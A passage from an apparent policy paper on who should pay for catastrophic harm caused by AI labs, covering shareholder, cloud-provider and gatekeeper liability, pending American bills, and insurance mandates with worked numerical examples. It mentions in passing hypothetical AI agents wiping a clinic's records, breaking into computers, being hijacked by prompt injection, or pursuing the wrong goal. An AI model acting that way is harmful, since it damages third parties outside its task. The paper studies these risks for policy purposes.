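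Researchers would have to count smaller incidents, such as break-ins by AI agents, and divide them by the amount of use, much as Boomhower divided blowouts by the number of active rigs. They could also measure precautions directly, such as how many days a lab spends testing a model before release, how much of its computing goes to safety research and how quickly it fixes dangerous flaws. Precautions may be the better guide to catastrophic risk, because a lab with few everyday failures could still be doing little to prevent rare ones.

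A lab's figures for its own safety testing would be hard to use unless someone checked them, particularly if the lab expected to be sued over them. American chemical plants report their own emissions, but the government audits them and can punish false reports. In one audit, the plants' estimates were within 3 percent of the inspectors' in most industries.

The data would also have to cover a change in the law that affected some companies and not others. This is difficult because there are only a few leading labs and each releases the same model everywhere. Akey and Appel's study covered thousands of parent companies. A study of businesses that deploy AI agents could be nearly as large, and could test whether the poorly capitalised ones have more accidents.

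A study of the cloud partners could use differences between states. Courts in California and Texas, for example, disagree over whether Amazon is liable as a seller of other companies' products. If they disagreed in the same way about AI models, researchers could check whether cloud companies vetted customers and restricted risky uses more strictly in California than in Texas. They would need the companies' internal records, since cloud companies don't normally publish which customers they turn away.

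## Extending liability to investors and cloud providers

If the hypothetical lab with $20 billion of assets causes $100 billion of harm, its victims are left $80 billion short, and present law would rarely make the lab's cloud partner cover the gap. A legislature could change that by treating the lab and its partner as one business, holding every shareholder liable for part of the shortfall, holding whoever controls the lab liable, or requiring cloud companies to refuse dangerous models.

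### One business, one debtor

In 1947 the lawyer Adolf Berle argued that a company's legal existence should rest on the real business behind it. He thought courts should be free to treat several companies as one if they were running a single business. Enterprise liability applies this idea to accidents, and might have let the pedestrian in *Walkovszky* collect from the other taxi companies.

The hard part is deciding when separate companies count as one business. Judges and scholars usually look at whether the companies are under common control, share staff, bank accounts and a name, and need each other's money to survive. American wage law has had a shorter test since 1961, which treats separate companies as one enterprise if they carry out related activities, under unified operation or common control, for a common business purpose. Under that law, a shop does not join its supplier's enterprise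 merely by signing a franchise or exclusive supply agreement.

SpaceX and its AI subsidiary would probably pass such a test, because SpaceX owns the subsidiary outright. The case for treating Amazon and Anthropic as one business is weaker. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's chips, sells them through Amazon's marketplace and has borrowed money from Amazon. But Amazon's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, the two companies have separate managers and accounts, and Amazon also backs OpenAI. Anthropic has similar ties to Google and Microsoft, so if such ties were enough, all three competing cloud companies would belong to the same enterprise.

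If a court treated the hypothetical lab and its partner as one business, the partner would owe the whole $80 billion, no matter how few shares it held. If the partner could pay, the combined business would have $100 billion to lose. Spending on care would rise from $184 million to $265 million, and the chance of disaster would fall from 0.25 percent to 0.05 percent.

Enterprise liability would fall on companies that own their AI business but not on those that only finance and supply one. Google could reduce its exposure by moving Gemini into a separate lab, keeping a non-voting 14 percent stake and renting computers to it. A rule meant to stop large firms from separating profit from risk might therefore encourage more of them to do so.

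Enterprise liability may also slow growth. *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm*, a study of corporate groups, contrasts Germany, where the law tends to treat a subsidiary as part of the group that controls it, with Great Britain, where it does so much less. The study found that groups in countries with stronger protection for parent companies split their assets among subsidiaries more finely, invested more and grew faster, but were also more likely to suffer a large fall in revenue. Countries differ in many other ways, so the law may not explain all of these differences.

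### A share of the shortfall for every shareholder

Under pro rata shareholder liability, each shareholder is liable for unpaid damages in proportion to its stake in the company. Liability depends only on who owns the shares, so there is no need to argue about what counts as one business. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, describe their rule as covering tort damages that exceed the company's net worth, so banks and suppliers could not use it to collect ordinary debts.

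In the example, a partner with 14.7 percent of the lab, Amazon's projected share of Anthropic at the public offering, would owe about $11.8 billion of the $80 billion. A partner with Google's 13.7 percent would owe about $11.0 billion. Neither would owe more if the other shareholders went bankrupt, so they would not need to monitor each other's wealth, which was one of Easterbrook and Fischel's main worries about unlimited liability. If the lab's shares had been worth $100 billion before the disaster, an investor holding $1,000 of them would owe $800.

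The rule would also make a solvent partner want the right amount of care. A partner with 14.7 percent of the shares bears 14.7 percent of the cost of care and would bear 14.7 percent of the full $100 billion. It would therefore want the lab to spend $265 million, the same amount a company liable for the full $100 billion would want. Having no votes would not reduce what the partner owed, but it would still make it harder for the partner to get the lab to spend that much.

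Suppose only these two partners could pay. The lab's shareholders would then have $42.7 billion to lose, including the lab's own assets. A lab run in their interest would spend about $222 million on care, the chance of disaster would be about 0.12 percent, and victims would collect $42.7 billion instead of $20 billion.

From 1849 to 1931, California had a similar rule, under which shareholders owed a proportional share of their companies' debts, including ordinary business debts. Companies still formed and sold shares there, and the economist Mark Weinstein found no clear effect on share prices when the state adopted limited liability. This makes it hard to believe that pro rata liability would destroy the stock market, although investors in the 1920s had little reason to fear a $100 billion accident.

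Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former financial regulator, raised the best-known objection to making shareholders liable in 1992. An American pension fund would value a share less if it might have to pay damages. A foreign fund with no property that American courts could reach would not, so it would outbid the pension fund. Shares would move to such investors, and share prices would hardly reflect the risk of damages. The pension fund could even keep most of the gains by paying the foreign fund to hold the shares and pass on the profits. The law would therefore change who owns the shares without making the company more careful.

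Hansmann and Kraakman replied that evasion on this scale would be expensive and that lawmakers could respond to it. The example supports their point about cost. At a 0.25 percent chance of disaster, the partner with 14.7 percent expects to pay about $29 million in damages. That is only 0.2 percent of its $14.7 billion stake, and the partner would have no reason to pay a foreign fund more than that to hold the shares. But investors of the kind Grundfest described already own part of the AI industry. Funds owned by Gulf states have bought shares in leading labs, and American courts might struggle to collect from them.

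Collecting from the other shareholders could also be slow. LoPucki objects that enforcing the rule would take thousands of lawsuits. Another law professor, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that Congress could make the rule work but a single state could not, because state courts often lack jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere. Suing only the largest shareholders would avoid most of the expense, and in a lab with two big cloud partners it might still recover more than a quarter of the shortfall.

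### Liability for whoever has control

Nina Mendelson, a law professor, proposed in 2002 that only shareholders able to control a company should lose the protection of limited liability. These shareholders can most easily learn about the company's risks and make it more careful, and they can also take money out of it before its victims sue.

Mendelson's test was whether a shareholder had the capacity to control the company, even if it never used that capacity. LoPucki's proposed federal statute would instead require actual control, and would also cover people and companies that control a business without owning shares. Whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable even if the harm came later, so a partner could not escape liability by selling its stake after a reckless release but before the resulting disaster. Victims could usually collect through a single lawsuit.

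The effect on the hypothetical lab depends on who controls it. If a parent company with enough money controls the lab, the parent would owe the $80 billion and so wants the lab to spend $265 million on care. If the founders control it, they would owe the same amount but may have little besides their shares, which the disaster would make worthless. If they have $5 billion of other wealth, they and the lab have $25 billion to lose between them, so the lab spends $196 million on care, and the chance of disaster falls only from 0.25 percent to 0.20 percent.

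Under Mendelson's test, Amazon and Google would probably not be liable for harms Anthropic causes, because they have almost no votes in the company. LoPucki's test could make them liable only if they directed Anthropic through their contracts with it. Even the founders might dispute that they control Anthropic, because a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of its board.

A deeper problem is that a firm can avoid liability based on control by giving up control, including control that makes a lab safer. Lenders faced this problem after a cloth-printing business in Georgia failed in the early 1980s. Fleet Factors, a finance company that had lent the business money against its plant, hired an auctioneer to sell the equipment. In 1984 federal inspectors found about 700 drums of toxic chemicals and a large amount of asbestos at the plant. The government paid for a clean-up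 and sued Fleet.

Federal law exempted a lender from liability if it held property only as security and did not take part in managing the site. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that a lender could lose this exemption by getting deeply involved in a borrower's finances, even if it never used its influence over how the borrower handled its waste.

The court expected lenders to respond by inspecting borrowers more carefully. Banks warned that they would stop lending instead. Soon afterwards, over 60 percent of banks in an American Bankers Association survey said they had turned borrowers away because of possible environmental liability, though the association was campaigning against the ruling.

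Congress sided with the banks in 1996. A lender now loses its exemption only if it takes charge of environmental compliance or runs the business, and the ability to influence a borrower is not enough. The statute also lists things a lender can safely do, such as inspecting the site, enforcing the terms of the loan and demanding a clean-up. The study of Southeastern plants found that pollution then rose, which suggests that the threat of liability had been making borrowers more careful. The banks could still have been right about lending, since liability could have affected both lending and pollution.

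The choice between Mendelson's test and LoPucki's therefore matters a great deal for safety. If liability depended on actual control, a partner that read a lab's test results and insisted on a delay would risk liability that a silent partner would avoid. If it depended on the capacity to control, a partner could reduce its risk by giving up votes and contractual rights, but not by staying silent. A legislature could reduce both problems by copying the 1996 list and stating that asking for safety tests, or refusing to sell a model that failed them, never counts as control.

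### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can also prevent harm by refusing to serve a customer. In 1986 Kraakman analysed the liability of "gatekeepers", who can stop someone else's wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs, as an accountant does by refusing to approve false accounts. Kraakman thought such liability was worth having only if penalties on the wrongdoer didn't work, gatekeepers had too little reason of their own to refuse, they could detect the wrongdoing at a reasonable cost, and the wrongdoer couldn't find another gatekeeper who would cooperate.

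A lab that cannot pay for a disaster meets the condition about penalties. A cloud company's ability to spot the danger depends on what it does for the lab. A company that only rents out computers knows who its customer is, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it can often tell when the customer is training a very large model. But it can't tell whether the model will break into a clinic's computers, and a lab that wants to protect its secrets won't let it inspect the model.

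A reseller can learn more because it runs the model for its own customers. It can test the model before offering it and, within the limits of its privacy promises, look for signs of misuse afterwards. It could refuse to list a model that failed the tests, withdraw a dangerous version or cut off a customer whose agents attack strangers.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A contributor to the forum discussion *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, suggesting that large computing providers scan their machines for models resembling banned ones, or run only models certified as safe. The contributor admits that people could get around these measures. Scanning, unlike checking a certificate,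 would also give cloud companies access to their customers' most valuable files.

Suppose a law barred cloud companies from running the hypothetical lab's new model until an outside tester confirmed that the lab had taken $265 million worth of care. A company that skipped the check would owe the victims whatever the lab could not pay. With $80 billion at stake, the company would check, and the lab would have to spend the $265 million to get its model run. The chance of disaster would fall to 0.05 percent even though the lab had only $20 billion. If the tester could verify only $200 million worth of care, the lab would spend only that much, and the chance would be about 0.18 percent. Either way, victims of a disaster would still be $80 billion short if the cloud company had obeyed the law.

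A lab could try to avoid a strict cloud provider by switching to another. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so if one refused to serve it, that would slow it down but not stop it. The duty would have to apply to all of these companies and to any data centre a lab built for itself, and it would still not apply to hosts in other countries.

Gatekeepers may also turn away harmless customers. A cloud company earns little from a start-up with ten employees but could owe billions if the start-up's model caused a disaster. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also sell their own models, so if they could decide what was unsafe, they could use safety as an excuse for refusing to serve a rival. Leaving the decision to independent testers would help with both problems, provided the testers knew what to look for.

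### How a liable financier can make accidents more likely

Extending liability to a lab's backers puts more money at stake, but it can make the lab less careful. In 1995 the economist Rohan Pitchford showed that this can happen when the backer is a lender that can't see how careful the borrower is.

Suppose half of the lab's $20 billion is a loan from its cloud partner, secured by the lab's property. In the earlier calculation, this left the owners with only $10 billion to lose, so they spent about $150 million on care and ran a 0.5 percent risk of disaster. The partner gets its money back whether or not a disaster happens, so it asks the lab to repay $10 billion, ignoring ordinary interest.

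Now a new law makes the partner pay whatever the victims cannot collect from the lab. If a disaster happens, all of the lab's $20 billion goes to the victims, and the partner loses its loan and owes another $80 billion, for a total loss of $90 billion. Half a percent of that is $450 million, so the partner must charge at least that much more for the loan to be worthwhile. The partner can't see how careful the lab is, so it can't offer a discount for care and raises the repayment to about $10.47 billion whatever the lab does.

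The lab makes this repayment only if there is no disaster, since a disaster would leave it with nothing. The higher charge therefore reduces only what the owners keep if there is no disaster. They now have $9.53 billion to lose, so they spend $147 million on care, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.525 percent.

| Rule after a disaster | Total harm | Lab must repay if there is no disaster | Owners can lose | Care | Chance of disaster |
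|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner collects before victims | $100 billion | $10.00 billion | $10.00 billion | $150 million | 0.500% |
| Victims collect before partner | $100 billion | $10.05 billion | $9.95 billion | $150 million | 0.503% |
| Partner owes the whole shortfall | $100 billion | $10.47 billion | $9.53 billion | $147 million | 0.525% |
| Partner owes the whole shortfall | $500 billion | $14.47 billion | $5.53 billion | $120 million | 0.905% |

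In the standing example, liability for the partner makes the lab only slightly less careful. That is not a serious argument against liability, particularly since the victims would collect $100 billion instead of $10 billion. But the effect grows with the harm. For a $500 billion disaster, making the partner fully liable would nearly double the risk. Above about $505 billion, a partner that could really be made to pay damages would refuse to lend whatever repayment the lab offered, because each increase would make the lab more careless, and refusal might be the best result for a model that dangerous.

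Pitchford concluded that a lender should often bear only part of the shortfall. Letting victims collect before the partner does is a mild version of this. Victims would receive $20 billion from the lab instead of $10 billion, and the chance of disaster would hardly change.

Later work qualified the result. Dieter Balkenborg pointed out in 2001 that the result depends on whether the lender or the borrower has the stronger bargaining position. Pitchford's lender only breaks even, so it passes the cost of liability on to the borrower. A lender that can set the terms of the loan already takes much of the borrower's profit. Once it is liable, it may do better by taking less, because a borrower with more to lose will be more careful. Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont had found in 1997 that full liability works well if a bank can observe how careful its borrower is, but partial liability is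 generally better if it can't.

Cloud partners probably have more bargaining power than Pitchford's lenders, because a leading lab can't easily replace its partner. They can also learn more about a lab's safety if they ask for test results and can interpret them. A partner could avoid most of the problem Pitchford describes by charging less for computing when an independent tester approved of the lab's precautions. But Anthropic's published terms tie its partners' money to revenue and computing capacity. A partner that became liable under those terms would be much more like Pitchford's lenders.

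### Ways around a new rule

A large firm could respond to any of these laws by restructuring. To avoid pro rata liability, for example, Amazon could move its Anthropic shares to a new company and give that company's shares to Amazon's shareholders. If Anthropic then caused an $80 billion shortfall, the new company would owe about $11.8 billion but own nothing except shares in a ruined lab. To recover the money, the law would have to make the new company's shareholders liable also.

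Amazon might not need a new company to reduce its liability. If it converted all its notes, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic and owe $18.9 billion of such a shortfall. If it left them unconverted, it would owe about $7 billion less and could still convert them if Anthropic's value rose. Lawmakers could close this gap fairly easily by counting convertible notes as shares.

Supply contracts are harder to deal with. Microsoft receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, so it would still benefit from OpenAI's success if it sold all its shares. Other cloud companies could likewise charge more for their computers instead of taking shares. A legislature could impose liability on anybody whose income rises with a lab's sales, but that would include many ordinary suppliers, and landlords who take a percentage of a tenant's revenue. Gatekeeper duties are the hardest to avoid in this way because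 they apply to a firm that supplies a lab with computers, however it is paid.

A lab could also try to avoid liability by moving its riskiest agent into a subsidiary with little money. Pro rata liability would still make the lab pay, because the lab would own all the subsidiary's shares. The lab would escape this liability if it sold the subsidiary and only licensed the model to it, unless a court found the lab liable as the model's maker.

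### What American bills would do

Pending federal bills mostly concern AI developers and deployers. The best-known recent example is the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. They published an outline on November 19, 2026. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described safety rules, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention compensation for victims.

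The sponsors released a draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The clinic whose records an agent wiped is one such third party, and the bill could spare it some of the difficulty of proving carelessness. But the liability the paper describes falls on developers, so victims with a clear right to sue could still go uncompensated if the developer can't pay.

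Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same aim. Trahan's other bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals mainly with oversight of the most advanced models. Its July text defines "deploy" to include making a model available to a third party for use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Resellers do this, but the definition alone doesn't make them liable, and Trahan has since revised the bill.

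Other drafts use broader terms. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and would override state AI laws. The Trump America AI Act would place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A victim might argue that Amazon is a deployer because it runs Claude on its own machines for customers, but owning shares in Anthropic would not make it one.

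The AI LEAD Act also has separate provisions for developers and deployers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would adapt product liability to AI, with claims for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about the product. It would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, so a company could become liable for a model it had already released. That would help past victims get compensation but couldn't make those earlier releases safer.

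Some bills would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from certain suits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill covering disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would protect a developer that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Under such a law, a lab that published the reports and was careless but not reckless could cause $100 billion of harm and owe nothing, so having more assets would give it no extra reason to be careful.

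The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written two model bills for state legislatures that would treat the same cloud partner differently. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers of advanced models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would extend that liability to companies with "day-to-day managerial authority" over how a lab develops, tests or releases its models. It would exempt passive investors, lenders, ordinary resellers and cloud companies that do not direct or materially shape the model.

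Amazon and Google would therefore probably owe nothing under that act for a catastrophe caused by Claude. The exemption for cloud companies may also discourage oversight, because a host that insisted on more tests might be said to "materially shape" the model's evaluation. The host would still owe nothing unless it also had day-to-day authority, but a cautious lawyer might advise it not to get involved.

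Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of a lab that can't pay, and it could reduce care. A lab with $40 billion would spend $219 million on care, instead of the $265 million it would spend under a perfectly enforced negligence rule. But after a disaster, its victims would get $40 billion from it instead of nothing.

The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would reach further. It covers defective models and counts companies that host a model for others or resell access to it as "distributors". A distributor whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. If the hypothetical lab's partner had sold the model that caused the disaster, victims could collect the missing $80 billion from the partner. The partner would therefore have a strong reason to see test results before selling the model. It would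 face much less liability risk if the model had reached the user through the lab's own website.

Both model bills would cancel contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. They would still let a lab promise to cover its cloud partner's losses, so the partner could pass the cost of smaller accidents back to the lab. Both also exclude passive investors from the definition of a developer, so even these bills, written by campaigners for stricter liability, would not make Amazon or Google pay simply for owning part of Anthropic.

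Trout prefers not to extend liability to more parties, because he finds that insurance improves safety most where the law channels liability to one party. If a lab, its investors and its cloud partners could all owe damages for the same disaster, each might buy its own insurance, and no single insurer would have as strong a reason to inspect the lab.

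## Insurance mandates, minimum capital and shared funds

A legislature could also leave liability with the lab and make sure that money is available to pay damages. An insurance mandate would forbid the lab to operate without liability insurance, and a minimum capital rule would require it to keep a minimum amount of its own money. The law could also create a fund, financed by other AI companies or by the government, for damages that the lab can't pay. Any of these would get more money to victims. Whether they would also make the lab more careful depends largely on whether careful labs pay less.

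### Why a lab won't fully insure itself

A lab that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because most of the benefit would go to the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $10,000 who has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to lose $1,000. If they pay a fair premium of $100 for $1,000 of cover, an accident will still take their remaining $9,900. Their expected cost rises to $1,090 because the premium pays for damages they would otherwise have escaped.

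The same is true of the hypothetical lab with $20 billion of assets that may cause $100 billion of harm. Suppose it buys another $20 billion of cover from an insurer that charges a premium equal to its expected payout and lowers the premium as the lab takes more care. Taking care now protects the lab's own assets and cuts its premium, so the lab behaves as if it had $40 billion to lose. On the made-up curve from earlier, it spends 50 × ln 80, or about $219 million, on care, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.25 percent to 0.125 percent.

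This insurance reduces the total cost to society, including harm to strangers, from $434 million to $344 million. But the lab pays more: care, its own expected losses and a $25 million premium come to $269 million, compared with $234 million without insurance. The lab won't buy this cover unless the law requires it to, and Shavell shows that it will then buy only the minimum.

Companies buy some liability insurance voluntarily, often because their customers insist on it. But customers usually want cover for losses they might suffer themselves.

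### What the insurer can see

If the insurer can't tell how careful the lab is and charges the same premium whatever it does, extra care no longer lowers the lab's premium. The lab therefore goes back to spending $184 million on care, the chance of disaster returns to 0.25 percent, and the fair premium doubles to $50 million. Victims could collect about $40 billion instead of $20 billion, but the insurance would not have made them any safer.

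Badly priced insurance can make a smaller disaster more likely. If the harm is $25 billion, an uninsured lab with $20 billion would lose all of it. If a policy pays the first $20 billion, the lab would lose only $5 billion, so it cuts its spending on care to $115 million, and the chance of disaster quadruples to 1 percent.

According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil would avoid this by having the insurance pay only after the lab has used up its own assets. The lab would then lose its $20 billion first, so it would spend $184 million on care even if its premium did not depend on how careful it was.

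| Insurance | Total harm | Care | Chance of disaster | Victims can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $184 million | 0.25% | $20 billion |
| $20 billion, premium follows care | $100 billion | $219 million | 0.125% | $40 billion |
| $20 billion, premium ignores care | $100 billion | $184 million | 0.25% | $40 billion |
| None | $25 billion | $184 million | 0.25% | $20 billion |
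| $20 billion, premium follows care | $25 billion | $196 million | 0.20% | $25 billion |
| $20 billion, premium ignores care | $25 billion | $115 million | 1% | $25 billion |
| Same, but the lab's own assets pay first | $25 billion | $184 million | 0.25% | $25 billion |

Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a minimum asset requirement. The people in his model can't raise more money, so an asset requirement only determines who may take part. It keeps out the poorest, who would be the least careful, but doesn't change how anybody else behaves. Insurance also makes people with limited assets more careful, if the premium depends on how careful they are. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement whenever insurers can observe care.

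When insurers can't observe care, either rule may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does 100 of harm, and spending 2.49 on care cuts its probability from 15 to 10 percent. Someone with assets of 50 expects to save 2.50 by taking care, slightly more than it costs, so they take it. If the law requires them to buy enough insurance to pay about 87, the premium leaves them with roughly 46. Care then saves them only about 2.3, so they stop taking it. But if care makes little difference to the risk, compulsory insurance can be the better rule, because it makes people pay for the harm they are likely to cause, and so they give up activities that aren't worth that harm.

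A capital rule is more attractive for companies than for the people in this model, because companies can often raise money. A lab that had to hold $40 billion would spend $219 million on care, and nobody would have to check how careful it was. But if keeping an extra $20 billion in reserve cost the lab 3 percent a year, it would pay $600 million a year for the same protection that well-priced insurance provides for $25 million.

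The money would also have to be available to victims. A lab could formally meet a capital requirement while owing far more to its cloud partners, who would share its assets with the victims in a bankruptcy. To prevent this, the law could require the lab to put the money in a trust that only accident victims could draw on.

Minimum asset requirements and insurance mandates can both backfire. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) changed Shavell's model so that care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability, and found that the best policy might then be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. AI labs can reduce both the probability and the size of harm, for example by testing a model to make an accident less likely and by releasing it slowly to limit the damage.

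### What insurers will sell

A mandate for $100 billion of cover would be impossible to meet today. Even Trout's limit of about $20 billion assumes that a company combines several policies, the largest of which are in the low billions. For catastrophic AI risks, the practical limit seems much lower. Insurers told Trout that they might sell policies of a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would go much beyond $500 million.

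These prices are 24 to 40 times what would be fair if the chance of a disaster were 0.25 percent. Insurers may think disasters are much more likely than that, or may be charging extra because they don't know how likely they are. For comparison, ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the maximum payout.

Existing policies would probably pay little after an AI catastrophe. Trout is almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for any one incident. In 2025 insurance brokers still expected ordinary policies to cover most of the smaller AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot making up facts. That is changing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than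 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that many American businesses in effect can't do anything they can't insure. This is probably truer of the dental wholesaler than of a leading lab. If the wholesaler uses its agent without insurance and the agent wipes the clinic's records, the clinic can collect only from the wholesaler's own assets.

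The large labs can act as their own insurers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can help a company put money aside, but the owner still bears any loss the captive pays.

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The company also said that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies going public list risks broadly, partly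 to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with what insurers told Trout.

A cloud partner could supply some of the missing cover. Under American oil pollution law, a shipowner can use a guarantor instead of insurance to show that it can pay for a spill. If a similar law required the hypothetical lab to show that it could pay $100 billion, its partner might guarantee the $80 billion that the lab doesn't have. The partner would then have a strong reason to ask for safety tests, and nobody would have to decide whether it controlled the lab. If the partner refused, the lab would have to raise the money elsewhere or not build the model.

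### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants a mandate that covers only the few frontier developers and only certain catastrophes. Each lab would need a policy of perhaps $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or harm from biological and chemical weapons, and it would need a high rating for financial strength.

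Labs also could not use pure captives, which are insurance companies that cover only their owners. Trout expects that Google and Microsoft would otherwise meet the mandate through captives, which would do little to correct their owners' overconfidence or curb the race for customers. Smaller rivals without captives might be unable to find insurance at all.

Since insurers probably wouldn't offer such large policies voluntarily, Trout would encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Most of the best-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals. The members pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other. They could also lend engineers who understand the technology to the mutual. If the labs failed to agree, the government could force insurers to pool their money and provide the cover jointly.

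Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that requires perhaps $100 million of cover from many AI companies for many kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for that business and spend little on studying each customer. They would probably also exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

In the running example, Trout's mandate would do very little to increase spending on care by giving the lab more to lose. An extra $2 billion of well-priced cover would raise that spending by about $5 million, to $189 million. Anthropic already has many times that amount. Even a premium of 10 percent of the cover, or $200 million a year, would be slightly more than one day of its third-quarter revenue.

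Trout instead relies on a specialised insurer, which would see dangers that a rushed or overconfident lab ignores and refuse cover until the lab dealt with them. A lab that had to stop work without insurance would have to comply. This could make even a rich lab more careful, but it depends on the insurer knowing what to ask for. The labs would also own the mutual, and might agree to be lenient with one another.

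An insurer's incentives depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. Trout points out that a single insurer for the whole industry might therefore prefer to keep standards low, because research that revealed better precautions would make it easier for victims to win in court. Under strict liability, the insurer pays even if the lab met the usual standard, so it gains more from preventing accidents.

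An insurance mandate also can't replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft state report, objected to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. If a lab isn't liable to its victims, its liability insurer doesn't have to pay them and has no reason to care whether the lab is safe.

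### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades without making their customers much safer. They expect AI insurance to have similarly little effect on safety.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies usually didn't have to report attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. The attackers also kept changing their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

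The insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They mostly relied on questionnaires, which missed technical details, and they feared that more thorough inspections would drive customers to competitors. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security often paid the same as one that didn't.

Even an insurer that wanted to reward good security had little evidence about which measures worked. Its own lawyers sometimes made this worse by keeping the details of an attack out of written reports to prevent their use in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers may help AI companies avoid liability without making their systems safer.

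This is a serious objection, because Shavell's case for insurance over minimum capital depends on premiums that reflect how much care the insured party takes. If AI insurers base premiums on revenue instead, the hypothetical lab will spend $184 million on care whether or not it is insured.

Trout replies that insurers can demand precautions even if they can't price them. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that doesn't use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard. An AI insurer could insist on protection against prompt injection, a trick in which hidden instructions take over a model. But insurers could demand multi-factor authentication because people already knew how to do it, and nobody has an equally simple fix for a model that pursues the wrong goal.

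Trout also argues that a crude premium can discourage a lab from releasing dangerous models, even if it doesn't make the lab more careful with those it does release. The running example supports this. An uninsured lab would build a model that brings in $250 million, because care and expected damages cost it $234 million. A flat premium of $50 million would raise the lab's costs to $284 million, so it would not build the model. That is the right decision, because the model's full cost is $434 million.

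Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study worked out from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. However, insurers failed to foresee an attack on the scale of September 11, which cost them $32.5 billion, and many had been covering terrorism at no extra charge.

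Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer that governments first require AI companies to report risks and incidents. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers, but reporting would at least produce data. Insurers could use that data too, so a reporting law would make an insurance mandate more likely to work.

### What the nuclear industry does

American nuclear power has the best-known system of compulsory insurance for catastrophes. In the 1950s private companies were reluctant to build reactors because nobody would insure them against an accident that could ruin a city. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much insurance as the market could offer, promised government money above that, and limited total liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the insurance.

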